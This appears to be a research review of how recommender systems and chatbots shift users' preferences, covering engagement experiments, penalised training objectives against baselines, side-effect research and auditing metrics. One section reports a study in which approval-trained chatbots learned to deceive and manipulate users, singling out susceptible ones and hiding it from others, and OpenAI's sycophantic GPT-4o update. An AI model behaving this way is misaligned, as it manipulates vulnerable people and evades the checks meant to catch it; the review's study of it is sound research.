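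Liu and colleagues cite a longer experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges led people to watch more balanced news over time but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. By contrast, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) found that people who deactivated Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections became less polarised and reported greater wellbeing. They also used Facebook less after the experiment ended. This is one of the few results that concern a lasting change in what people want, although it concerns only their desire for the platform itself. Deactivation removes the ranking, friends' posts, advertisements and the habit of checking all at once, so the experiment doesn't show which of these had kept people coming back.

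The one-sided system in the YouTube experiments recommended a fixed mix of videos. It did not learn from viewers or try to maximise their viewing time. In one experiment, it increased time on the site by about seven minutes among moderates who started with a liberal video. In another, it reduced time on the site by about five minutes among moderates who started with a conservative video. A system that maximised engagement would have kept the one-sided mix only in the first case.

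### Chatbots trained on approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what chatbots learn when training rewards them for users' approval. Language models played the users in conversations such as therapy sessions and requests for advice. The chatbots learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned better feedback. When only a small minority of users responded well to manipulation, the chatbots learned to recognise those users from the conversation and manipulate them, while behaving normally with everyone else. Some of the safeguards the researchers tried reduced the manipulation, but others made it subtler.

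Optimisation was clearly the cause here, whereas none of the feed experiments can show that it was. But the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond, and they measured what the chatbots did, not how the users' preferences changed. The results show that training on approval can produce a chatbot that targets susceptible people, but not how many people are susceptible or what happens to them.

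OpenAI encountered a milder version of the problem with real users. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the chatbot had become sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI (2025) explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

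OpenAI's routine evaluations of the new, sycophantic version had looked good, and users in a small product test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the chatbot's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway. In an earlier post, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

This is OpenAI's explanation of its own mistake, and several things changed at once, so it can't establish how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI did not report whether the update changed what any user believed or wanted. The case is good evidence that optimising for approval can change a chatbot in ways its developer doesn't intend, but measuring the effects on users would require a separate study.

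Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI ran a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

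People who chose to use the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the trial. This doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, because the researchers randomised the type of chatbot and conversation, not the amount of use. Lonely people may instead talk to chatbots more. The differences between the randomised groups were smaller and less consistent. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether they would have been better off without one. It also didn't compare a chatbot trained for engagement with one trained for something else.

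### Whether anyone's preferences were overwritten

Several of these experiments provide good evidence of influence on opinions and feelings, but none demonstrates overwriting. To overwrite someone's preferences, a system has to replace them, so that the person no longer values what they used to.

The effects are small. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.12 standard deviations moves a person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. X's algorithm also seems to have mostly affected people who already leaned in the direction it pushed them. In the seven-week study, the change came from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely moved. In the vector model, this looks more like a user going from (1, 0.2) to (1.1, 0.2) than one going from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Gauthier and colleagues warn that their sample was too small to test differences between such groups reliably.

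However, these are averages, which can hide large changes in a few people when most don't change at all. The average warmth towards the other party that Piccardi and colleagues measured would fall by two points if everyone became two points colder, or if one person in twenty became forty points colder and nobody else changed. A researcher could distinguish these cases by looking at the spread of individual changes, but with only one survey before and one after, a few real collapses in warmth would be hard to tell from careless answers.

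The null results are only partly reassuring. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed a small, highly susceptible group, and the simulated chatbots learned to find such a group and leave everyone else alone. If a real system did the same, the average effect would be almost zero, and most of these experiments would not detect the few people whose preferences it had overwritten.

A direct test would need to follow the same people for longer and ask about their tastes as well as their politics. Researchers would first record what participants choose from a varied set of items, then randomly assign them to systems trained for different objectives. Some months after taking the systems away, they would offer participants the same choice again. If people went back to their old choices, the system's influence was temporary. If they no longer wanted what they had before, while the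 comparison group still did, that would be evidence of overwriting.

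## Scoring a preference change against a baseline

Measuring how much a feed has changed someone's preferences requires a baseline, an estimate of how those preferences would have developed without the feed. In an experiment, the comparison group provides this baseline. A recommender in training has no comparison group, so its designers have to build a baseline into the score. Carroll and colleagues proposed a way to do this in the 2022 paper where they called engagement metrics preference-change-agnostic.

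*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) defines "safe shifts" as courses of preferences that it assumes won't go badly wrong, and flags a policy for investigation if it takes users far from them. It doesn't try to define good and bad changes. An earlier abstract of the work, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), applied "safe" to policies instead of shifts. In both versions the designer has to choose a baseline and a way to measure the distance from it.

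### The distance D

Write u_t for the preferences that a policy has induced by step t, b_t for the baseline preferences at the same step, and x_t for the item the user picks under the policy. The distance is

D = Σ (u_t·x_t − b_t·x_t)

Both terms measure how much the same items are worth to the user. The first uses the preferences the policy has produced, and the second uses the preferences the user would have had under the baseline. The paper averages over choices because they involve chance, and over the baseline where it is uncertain.

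D is small when the items would have pleased the baseline user about as much as they please the real one. In the five-step example, with the starting preferences as the baseline, D is 5.7 for a feed of B and 0 for a feed of A. D has the same units as engagement, so a designer can subtract it from an engagement score. Carroll and colleagues say that other measures of distance could easily replace it.

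One reason to replace D is that it registers a preference change only if the change affects the value of the items the user picked. Suppose someone starts with preferences (1, 0.5), a strong interest in politics and a weaker one in cooking. A feed of only politics, with items (1, 0), shifts their preferences to (1, 0). Each item is worth 1 under both sets of preferences, so D is 0 even though the person has lost interest in cooking.

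Unlike an ordinary distance, D can also be negative. If a user grows bored and moves from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0) while still seeing A, each showing adds 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 to D. D therefore scores the bored user as closer to the baseline than a user whose preferences haven't changed.

### Two baselines

The first baseline is the user's initial preferences (b_t = u₀ at every step), so any departure from them counts as potentially problematic. Carroll and colleagues call this proposal very crude, but it requires no theory of how people develop, and it gives a system no credit for value that exists only because the user has changed.

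The first baseline also flags harmless changes. The second, natural preference shifts, is meant to allow for them. Carroll and colleagues start from an ideal user who could see and take in all the content there is, and who had full control over how their own preferences developed. Nobody can collect data from such a person, so the researchers approximate the ideal with the preferences a user would develop with a feed of random items, which at least removes the system's power to steer. They describe this as roughly like having no recommender.

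### The penalised objective

Let E be engagement, the value of the chosen items by the user's current preferences. Let I be the value of the same items by the initial preferences, and N their value by the natural ones. The two distances are then E − I and E − N. A designer who subtracts both from engagement, with weights ν₁ and ν₂, gets

E − ν₁(E − I) − ν₂(E − N) = (1 − ν₁ − ν₂)E + ν₁I + ν₂N

Penalising the distance therefore amounts to maximising a weighted average of three scores. These rate the recommendations by the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with a random feed. Carroll and colleagues weighted the three scores equally in their experiments (ν₁ = ν₂ = 1/3).

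The formula also puts a limit on the weights. If ν₁ and ν₂ add up to 1, the user's current preferences drop out of the score, and if they add up to more than 1, the system gains when people value their feed less. (One listing of the algorithm in the paper's appendix adds D where the derivation subtracts it. This is presumably a slip, since adding D would reward the shifts that the trained system avoided.)

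Carroll and colleagues present the average as a way of hedging, because they don't know what a change in preferences is worth.

### The initial-preference term in the five-step example

If the designer uses only the initial-preference term, with weight ν, a feed of A still scores 5 over five steps because it leaves the user unchanged. A feed of B scores 5.7 on engagement and 0 under the user's initial preferences, for a total of 5.7 × (1 − ν). A therefore scores higher for any ν above about 0.12.

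A longer horizon needs a larger weight, because B's lead in engagement keeps growing:

| Weight ν | B beats A from a horizon of |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 steps |
| 0.1 | 5 steps |
| 0.2 | 8 steps |
| 0.3 | 26 steps |
| 1/3 | never |

At a weight of 1/3, B's long-run score falls from 1.5 per step to 1, the same as A's, so B never makes up for its slow start. If the new preferences yielded 3 per step instead of 1.5, the designer would need a weight of 2/3 to rule out the change at every horizon. A fixed weight therefore gives the least protection against the shifts with the highest yield.

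Like a path-specific objective, the term can also let the system follow a preference change that it didn't start. Suppose a friend has moved the user's preferences to (0.6, 0.8). With a weight of 1/3, A scores 0.73 for the next showing and B scores 0.8, so the system shows B.

### The simulated feed

Carroll and colleagues tested the objective on simulated users because they needed to observe users' preferences. The simulation represents each user's preferences and each item as directions on a circle. An item is worth 1 to a user if the two directions match, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The content is spread evenly around the circle, and at each step the recommender picks one of six mixes of it, each centred on a different direction. Over ten steps, no policy can score more than 10 on any of the three measures.

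All users start near 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°. Users choose most consistently in two regions, around 80° and 270°. The region around 270° is more profitable because users there are more predictable.

Carroll and colleagues adapted their rule for how users change from *A theory of chosen preferences*, a 2021 paper by the economist Douglas Bernheim and colleagues. Under this rule, users partly choose their own preferences and lean towards convenient ones. After each slate, a simulated user expects later slates to resemble the most common items in the current one. The user then weighs possible new preferences by how much they would enjoy those items, judged 90% by their present preferences and 10% by the new ones. If a feed keeps offering one kind of content, its users gradually come to like it.

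With a random feed, users' preferences spread out somewhat and drift towards 80°. The recommender that Carroll and colleagues trained for long-run engagement moved them the other way, to cluster around 270°, and the short-sighted recommender had a weaker effect in the same direction. Because 270° is 140° from where the users began, an item at exactly 270° would have been worth about −0.77 to the average user at the start. It would be worth −0.98 to a user at 80°.

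The paper's main results, each averaged over 1,000 simulated users, are below. The last two rows follow from the first three by subtraction.

| Score over ten steps | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Short-sighted, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement (E) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| By initial preferences (I) | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By natural preferences (N) | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
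| Sum of the three | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |
| Distance from initial (E − I) | 3.72 | 7.57 | 2.59 | −0.93 |
| Distance from natural (E − N) | 3.70 | 8.58 | 3.10 | 0.71 |

Unpenalised long-horizon training scores best of the four on engagement alone but worst against either baseline, which agrees with the plots of how its users' preferences moved. In this simulation, then, the baseline metrics can flag a policy that moves people's preferences a long way. The test is fair because neither of the two unpenalised systems was trained on the baseline scores.

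The systems in the table were trained and scored with direct access to users' true preferences. On a real platform, designers would have to estimate all three scores from slates and choices.

### How much engagement the penalty costs

Penalised training lowers engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a fall of about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but few companies would agree. Since the model equates engagement with value, users also get less out of each visit. Compared with the short-sighted system, the loss is only 8%.

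Part of the 30% loss is an artefact of what engagement counts. The unpenalised system scored 7.49 by moving people's preferences to a region where they were easier to satisfy, and judged by their original preferences, its items had no net value. Someone who thinks that change illegitimate won't count all of the missing engagement as a loss. But that is a judgement about the change itself, and a company comparing the two systems on its dashboard would see only that the penalised one had lower engagement.

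The last column also shows a negative distance for the penalised system, whose items were worth 6.21 by the users' initial preferences and only 5.28 by their current ones. Its users' preferences had changed anyway, and it kept choosing items that suited their earlier preferences better. A person whose tastes had changed for their own reasons would find such a feed slightly out of date.

The penalised short-sighted system's result is harder to interpret. Its engagement was 6.20, higher than the ordinary short-sighted system's 5.71, although it was also trained to please two other versions of the user. A short-sighted system doesn't plan for total engagement, so its total can rise by accident. Carroll and colleagues call the penalised system's behaviour somewhat arbitrary, because it optimises the combined score one step at a time.

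### Judging a policy by the score it was trained on

The paper treats the sum of the three scores as a better proxy for true value than any one of them. In its introduction, the paper uses this sum to rate the long-horizon system 35% worse than the short-sighted one (6.33 against 9.69), and the short-sighted one 40% worse than the penalised system (9.69 against 16.05).

The second comparison favours the penalised system by construction because, with equal weights, the sum is three times the objective that the system was trained to maximise. A high sum shows that the training worked, but it can't show that the sum measures what is good for users, just as a high engagement score can't show that engagement is good for them.

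The ranking doesn't depend much on the equal weights, however. If both baselines get the same weight, the penalised long-horizon system beats the unpenalised one whenever each baseline's weight is above about 0.135, which leaves up to about 0.73 for engagement. The unpenalised system ranks higher if the baselines get no weight. The simulation can't determine how much weight they should get.

The improvement from 6.33 to 16.05 is also weak evidence of what a platform could expect, because its size depends on where Carroll and colleagues placed the two regions, how consistent they made the users there, and how readily they let users change.

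### A random feed also moves people

Comparing against natural preference shifts doesn't fully isolate the recommender's influence, because the random feed used as the baseline also affects users. In the simulation, it moves them towards 80° because they find preferences there convenient to hold. The long-horizon system exploits the same mechanism at 270°. The paper calls the shift under the random feed natural, but both shifts are responses to what users see.

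The five-step example gives an awkward result when the baseline is a random feed, because that feed also changes preferences. Suppose it shows A or B with equal chance at each step. About half of its users will see B on the first showing, and by step 4 most will have seen it at least twice. The average user's preferences then move from (1, 0) through (0.8, 0.4), (0.55, 0.65) and (0.35, 0.8) to about (0.21, 0.89). The table scores the two constant feeds against this sequence.

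| Score over five steps | Always A | Always B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement | 5 | 5.7 |
| By initial preferences | 5 | 0 |
| By natural preferences | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| Average of the three | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Distance from natural | 2.1 | 1.6 |

A feed of A leaves the user's preferences unchanged, while a feed of B overwrites them but stays closer to their natural course. If the natural course were the only baseline, B would score better on the penalised objective at any penalty weight. A scores better on the three-way average only because the initial preferences are also a baseline, which is an argument for the hedging that Carroll and colleagues recommend.

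The result also depends on the catalogue. If only one item in ten is B, the distances become 0.4 for A and 4.6 for B, and the natural baseline gives the answer most people would expect. This isn't an issue in the paper's simulation, because the content is spread evenly. On a real platform, the people who upload content respond to what the recommender promotes. If it promotes gambling streams for two years, they will make up more of the catalogue, and a taste for them will look more natural than before when measured against a random sample.

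A random feed is also some way from the ideal it stands in for, in which the user has seen everything and decides for themselves what to become. It removes the recommender's influence, but it gives users even less control over what they see than an ordinary feed does, since they can't search, follow anyone or ask for more of the same.

### Welcome changes

Carroll and colleagues accept that no list of safe shifts will be complete, so their method will penalise some harmless policies. They also say that nobody should want a system that tries to keep people's preferences static, which the initial-preference term would do on its own. Users like the thriller reader would lose out, because the penalised system would keep them away from demanding novels.

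The penalty is only a weight, so a sufficiently rewarding change can still outweigh it. With a weight of 1/3 on initial preferences and a long horizon, this happens when the user gets more than 1.5 times as much from each item after the change as before. But this test selects for changes that make people more engaged, so it may readily allow a compulsive habit and block a modest improvement in someone's reading.

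Ashton and Franklin (2022) centre their criticism on this in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. They find the reasoning behind penalising unnatural shifts promising but the execution lacking. Some users like how a feed is changing them, and a random feed can't reveal which users do. They argue that a system has to learn people's meta-preferences, their preferences about their own preferences, to find out. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that slowly brought him to like mushrooms would help him, but scoring the change against either baseline could penalise it.

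Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change a user and ask permission before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers in advance. This would separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones when people know what they want to become. They concede that a recommender might then change people's meta-preferences, and so get their permission for whatever it did next.

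### The same choice in research on side effects

Researchers who train robots and game-playing agents faced the problem of choosing a baseline before recommender designers did. An agent rewarded only for its task may break things along the way, so designers subtract a penalty from its reward for changing its surroundings. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) divide such a penalty into a baseline state of the world and a measure of deviation from it. Carroll and colleagues say that their safe shifts correspond to the baseline. The known faults of each baseline apply fairly directly to preferences too.

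The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent was switched on. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a small simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to prevent the meal, which the researchers call interference.

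For a recommender, the equivalent baseline is the user's initial preferences, which create the same incentive to obstruct changes that the system didn't cause. Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. In this version, he recovers if the system leaves him alone. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when he signs up, a system that scores everything by his initial preferences does best by showing him conspiracy theories for ever, which prevents his recovery. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They make a similar point about a therapy chatbot that encourages a client's unhealthy patterns of thought because he endorsed them at the start.

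A second baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had never acted. This removes the reason to interfere but introduces another fault, called offsetting. In another simulation, a vase is moving towards the end of a conveyor belt, where it will fall and break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline, and the agent puts the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.

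In a recommender, natural preference shifts serve as this baseline, with a random feed in place of doing nothing. Suppose a random feed would have drawn someone into gambling streams, but the recommender has kept them on thrillers. Say each kind of item is worth 1 to a person who likes it and 0 to a person who doesn't. With a weight of 1/3 on the natural baseline, the thrillers score 2/3 per step, because the same person would have had no interest in them after a random feed. If the recommender let the person slide into gambling after all, it would score 1 per step, so the penalty would reward it for undoing the good it had done.

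Krakovna and colleagues prefer a third baseline, which compares the present state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing on its latest step only. The agent is then penalised for each change once, when it makes it, and has no reason to reverse the change later. Applied to preferences, this baseline would stop the system from pushing a contented user back to their earlier preferences, but it would also penalise the system only once for overwriting them. In the five-step example, B earns 0.5 more than A at every step after the change, so over a long enough horizon the extra reward would outweigh any one-time penalty.

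A step-by-step comparison can also miss delayed effects. An agent that puts a vase on the belt has done no damage yet, and when the vase breaks, doing nothing on the latest step would not have saved it. Krakovna and colleagues deal with this by simulating what would follow from each of the two states if the agent stopped acting. To do the same for a feed, a designer would have to predict, for example, how joining a group today will change someone by next spring.

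Unlike D, the second part of the penalty, the measure of deviation, need not count every change. Some measures count only losses, such as states of the world that the agent can no longer reach. A version for preferences might penalise a system when a user loses an interest but not when they gain one. The thriller reader could then take up novels without the system incurring a penalty, provided they still enjoyed thrillers. A new gambling habit would also go unpenalised, so the designer would still need a way to distinguish it from a new interest in novels.

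Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) argue in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that doing nothing isn't always safe either. An agent driving a car on a motorway would crash if it did nothing. A random sample of everything on a video site would be a poor standard of safety for a thirteen-year-old. They also point out that offsetting is sometimes desirable. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it so that the wind doesn't knock anything over, and a recommender that has accidentally given someone an unwelcome fixation should presumably try to reverse it. No existing baseline encourages this kind of offsetting while preventing the harmful kind, so Lindner and colleagues call for a new one.

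Penalising all impact rests on the stated assumption that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves, so most large changes would make it worse. This is reasonable for a living room, but less convincing for the tastes of someone who has spent ten years using other companies' feeds, because those feeds may have shaped their tastes.

The problem remained open in later papers. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced simulated environments for testing side effects, called finding the best training baseline "very much an unsolved problem". *Low impact agency* (2023), a review, again faults the starting-state baseline for interference and the inaction baseline for offsetting.

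### A baseline that depends on the setting

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, keep the comparison with a baseline but change both of its parts. One change is to let the baseline policy vary with the system's purpose. It may be minimal intervention for some systems, but for a teaching system it could be what a human tutor would do. A program that led a pupil to enjoy mathematics would then not be penalised if a good tutor would have had a similar effect. This handles some welcome changes better than a random feed can, but someone has to decide what a good tutor does. The choice of baseline is less obvious for an entertainment feed, which has no equivalent of a tutor.

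Their distance compares the two sets of preferences directly rather than through the items the user picked, so it would register the lost interest in cooking that D misses. They also set a budget that limits the distance, instead of subtracting the distance from the score.

The formula compares average preferences under the two policies, so opposite changes can cancel out. Suppose political preferences run from −1 to 1 and everyone starts at 0. If a feed moves half its users to −1 and the other half to 1, the average stays at 0. If the baseline feed changes nobody, the distance between the two averages is also 0, even though the first feed has moved every user as far as the scale allows. Comparing each user with their own baseline before averaging would avoid this.

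Kanwal and Tran offer a framework without experiments and leave the choice of baseline as an open research question. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention isn't enough where people's preferences are already developing in a harmful direction, as with addiction, discrimination and violence. A system that stays close to that baseline lets the harm continue, so it has to depart from the baseline to help the person.

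## Predicting preference change before a system is released

To score a feed against a baseline, a platform needs to know the preferences people develop with the feed and the ones they would have developed otherwise. It can't observe either, and before release it doesn't even have clicks from the new system. Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose forecasting both sets of preferences from records of how people used earlier recommenders.

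### Learning preferences from slates and choices

The records contain the slates each user saw and the item they picked from each one. Carroll and colleagues train a transformer to predict a user's preferences at step t+1 from the user's slates and choices up to step t. Its output, called a belief, gives a probability for each set of preferences the user might have.

Nobody can mark that belief right or wrong, since the records contain no preferences. The method therefore converts it into a prediction of the user's next pick. The choice model gives the chance that a user with preferences u picks item x from the next slate, and averaging over the belief gives

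Predicted chance of picking x = Σ (chance of picking x with preferences u) × (belief in u)

where the sum covers every possible u. Training adjusts the transformer so that it gives a higher probability to the items people really picked.

Suppose the transformer assigns a 70% probability to (1, 0), a user who likes only politics, and 30% to (0, 1), a user who likes only cooking. The next slate holds one item of each kind. If the constant in the choice model is 1, the first user picks politics 73% of the time and the second 27%. The predicted chance of a politics pick is therefore 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.27, or 59%. If users with similar histories pick politics only half the time, training shifts probability towards (0, 1).

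The method doesn't need a theory of how preferences change. If several cooking slates in a row tend to make people pick more cooking, the transformer can learn that pattern from the records. In earlier simulations, researchers had to write the rule for preference change themselves.

### Forecasting a new recommender

To forecast the effect of a new policy, the program starts from a user's real history and repeats four steps:

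1. The transformer outputs a belief about the user's next preferences.
2. The new policy produces a slate from the history so far.
3. The program uses the belief and the choice model to draw a simulated pick from that slate.
4. It adds the slate and the pick to the history, as if they were real.

Each run gives one possible future, and the average over many runs is the forecast.

Carroll and colleagues trained the transformer on 7,500 ten-step histories from their simulated users, then used it to forecast how preferences would drift with a random feed. The forecast resembled the actual drift. This was a fairly easy case, because half of the histories came from a recommender that showed the random feed's mix at least four times out of five. Forecasting is harder for a policy that produces histories unlike any in the training data, because the transformer has to extrapolate. The researchers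 hope that real records, which come from many different policies, will be varied enough for such forecasts.

A forecast that starts from a user's current preferences also misses any effect earlier recommenders have already had on them. Carroll and colleagues train two more networks to estimate what a user's preferences would have been if another policy had served the user from the first visit. The first network infers the user's initial preferences from later slates and choices, and the program then corrects this estimate using the user's first choice. The second makes forecasts like the original transformer, but also takes the estimated initial preferences as an input. The program can then simulate the user from the first visit, running the same four steps with the alternative policy. Penalised training needs such estimates to compare each user with their own baseline.

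These estimates were somewhat less accurate than the ordinary forecasts. The backward network recovers only preferences, not the rest of the user's state. Recovering preferences is also harder if a feed has overwritten them. Suppose two showings of B from the five-step example moved every user to (0, 1), whatever they liked before. Their later picks would then reveal nothing about their original preferences, and if the records began at step 2, the network could only guess that those preferences were typical of new users.

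### Why the choice model has to be assumed

A user's preferences can't be inferred from their choices alone. Suppose a user who sees slates of one politics item and one cooking item starts picking politics 88% of the time instead of 73%. Their preferences may have moved from (1, 0) to (2, 0), or they may still be at (1, 0) while the constant in the choice model has risen from 1 to 2 because the user now chooses more consistently. Both explanations fit the same records, although only the first involves a preference change.

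Carroll and colleagues considered learning the choice model and how preferences change together. They point out that the standard algorithm for this kind of problem, Baum-Welch, assumes that the hidden state changes linearly and that its number of dimensions is known. They expect neither assumption to hold for people, so they fix the choice model in advance.

Even then, different beliefs can predict the same choices. Believing that a user is equally likely to be a politics fan or a cooking fan gives each item a 50% chance of being chosen, and so does being certain that the user likes both equally. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the correct belief may therefore be unidentifiable, meaning that no amount of choice data would single it out. This wasn't a problem in their experiments, which they attribute to the transformer representing its beliefs as a mixture of bell-shaped curves around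 the circle of possible preferences. Real preferences won't fit on a circle, so it is hard to know whether a similar assumption would help.

They also tested what happens when the choice model is wrong. The simulated users choose more consistently in some regions of the circle than in others, and the researchers gave the transformer an inaccurate version of that pattern. Its estimates stayed close to those of an ideal calculation based on exactly how users change. Larger errors gave worse results, but they also made the transformer worse at predicting what users pick, so a platform could compare choice models by how well they predict real behaviour.

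This is a mild test, because the formula was right and only its constants were wrong. On X, people reply to posts that offend them, so if a model treated every response as a sign of liking, the formula itself would be wrong. Predictive accuracy also cannot distinguish between two explanations that predict the same picks, as in the 88% example.

Economists have a related problem in telling whether a choice changed people's tastes or reflected tastes they already had. If people who watch one crime series go on to watch five more, the first may have given them a taste for the genre, or they may have had it all along. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, traces this problem to James Heckman's 1981 work.

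### How accurate the forecasts were

Carroll and colleagues trained two long-horizon recommenders directly on the simulated users and two on the transformer's imitation of those users. They scored all four twice, once with the users' true preferences and once with the transformer's estimates. The total below is the sum of engagement, the value of the same items by the users' initial preferences, and their value by the users' natural preferences. The distances are differences between the paper's figures.

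| Recommender | True total | Estimated total | True distance from natural | Estimated distance from natural |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unpenalised, trained on users | 6.33 | 8.91 | 8.58 | 3.53 |
| Penalised, trained on users | 16.05 | 14.87 | 0.71 | 1.54 |
| Unpenalised, trained on the imitation | 3.36 | 7.17 | 8.23 | 5.01 |
| Penalised, trained on the imitation | 15.52 | 15.15 | 1.05 | 1.37 |

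The estimates put both penalised systems well above both unpenalised ones, which is correct. A company choosing between them would choose the right kind.

However, the estimates make the harmful systems look much better than they are. The unpenalised system trained on users has a true distance of 8.58 from the natural baseline, but its estimated distance is less than half that. Designers who investigated only policies with an estimated distance above 4 would miss it. One likely reason for the underestimate is that the system steers users into histories that were rare in the old records, where the transformer predicts more typical behaviour, but the paper doesn't test this.

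The estimates rank the penalised systems correctly against the unpenalised ones but reverse the two penalised systems, although Carroll and colleagues write that they keep the policies in the same order. The penalised system trained on the imitation has a higher estimate than the other (15.15 against 14.87) but a lower true score (15.52 against 16.05). The difference is small, but it is in the direction we would expect when the same model trains and grades a system, since the system can gain from the model's mistakes. The largest overestimate, 3.81, also belongs to a system trained on the imitation. It would be safer to grade a recommender with a separate model trained on different records.

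The result for penalised training is more encouraging, because training on the imitation lowered the true total by only about 3%. A company could therefore avoid exposing real people to a half-trained recommender. The table leaves out short-sighted systems, whose ordinary version had a true total of 9.69. This is close to the harmful system's estimate of 8.91, so the method might not distinguish the two.

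### Other ways in which people might change

All of these results rely on one rule for how users change, taken from an economic theory in which people drift towards convenient preferences. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, object that Carroll and colleagues never discuss whether this theory applies to people using a recommender. They propose starting from effects that psychologists have measured, and turn three of these into formulas. Here u is the user's preferences, x the item shown, and γ the speed of change. The last column applies each formula to a user at (1, 0) who sees the item (0, 1), with γ = 0.1.

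| Effect | Change in u | New preferences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mere exposure: people grow to like what they see often | γ(x − u) | (0.9, 0.1) |
| Operant conditioning: people turn towards items that are better than expected and away from worse ones | γ × size of surprise × (±x − u) | (0.92, −0.08) |
| Hedonic adaptation: people return to their usual state | γ(usual preferences − u) | (1, 0) |

(The first row is the rule that Lankireddy and colleagues use, but with a step size that stays fixed. In the second row, the user expected an item worth 1 and got one worth 0. In the third, their usual preferences are (1, 0).)

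Depending on which psychological effect is assumed, a single cooking video can create a slight liking, a slight dislike or no change. The long-run forecasts differ even more. If a recommender always shows the item with the highest predicted score, mere exposure shifts the user's preferences all the way to that item. Under operant conditioning, the user likes the item more and more until it stops exceeding expectations, then loses interest and eventually takes up something else. If hedonic adaptation acted alone, no feed could overwrite anyone's preferences.

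Psychologists have found evidence that exposure to something can make people like it more or less. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues cite, each further viewing of a product raised ratings of its shape by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. In another, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it. Neither result shows how a year of recommendations would affect people's preferences.

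Curmei and colleagues also consider unbounded interest implausible, which counts against Jiang and colleagues' model of runaway interest. Curmei and colleagues acknowledge that their own formulas are equally untested on real recommenders, and they know of no psychological evidence for the swings that their version of operant conditioning predicts.

The criticism applies more to the test than to the estimation method. The transformer learns from the records how people change, so it could in principle learn any of these effects. But Carroll and colleagues did not test it on any of them. Repeating the test with each effect would show whether the ranking still holds.

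A simulation by Curmei and colleagues illustrates what a company could miss without such a forecast. It tests a recommender that shows only items in the direction the user's estimated preferences have just moved. If preferences are fixed, this recommender does worse than an ordinary one that favours high-scoring items. If preferences follow mere exposure, it achieves higher engagement and more varied consumption, because it keeps pushing users on to new tastes. In that case, a company that tracked engagement and diversity would prefer the recommender designed to change users' preferences.

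### Measuring users' power over their feeds

An auditor can avoid estimating preferences by measuring how much control users have over what they see. In *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, Akpinar, Liu and colleagues (2022) argue that a narrow feed doesn't prove that the recommender is at fault, because some people watch only dog videos whatever else is on offer. They propose testing how the recommendations would differ if the user had behaved differently. One such test measures reachability, which is how high a user could raise their chance of being recommended a particular item by changing a limited number of ratings.

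Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, extend this to several steps. The future reachability of item j over k steps is

max over f₁, …, f_k of E[P(the system recommends j at step t+k, if the user rates by f₁, …, f_k)]

Each f is a rule for rating whatever the system shows at one step, and E averages over the items it might show along the way. Past reachability keeps the items that the user actually saw and changes only the ratings. For someone whose feed is full of cats, the past version tests whether giving cats low ratings would have prevented the feed from becoming this way, and the future version tests whether they can now switch to dogs.

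A second metric, instability, measures how much one user can disturb another's feed:

max over f₁, …, f_k of E[distance between user 1's recommendations with and without user 2 rating by f₁, …, f_k]

Sharma and colleagues calculated these metrics for recommenders trained on about a million film ratings from 6,040 people. They report lift, the chance of being recommended a film after the change in ratings divided by the chance before. When the recommender strongly favoured its top-scoring films, changing the last five steps of ratings gave several films a lift of around 1,000. With a more random recommender, most lifts were barely above 1 and the highest were around 10. Even with a large lift, the chance can still be small, since a thousandfold increase turns one in a million into one in a thousand.

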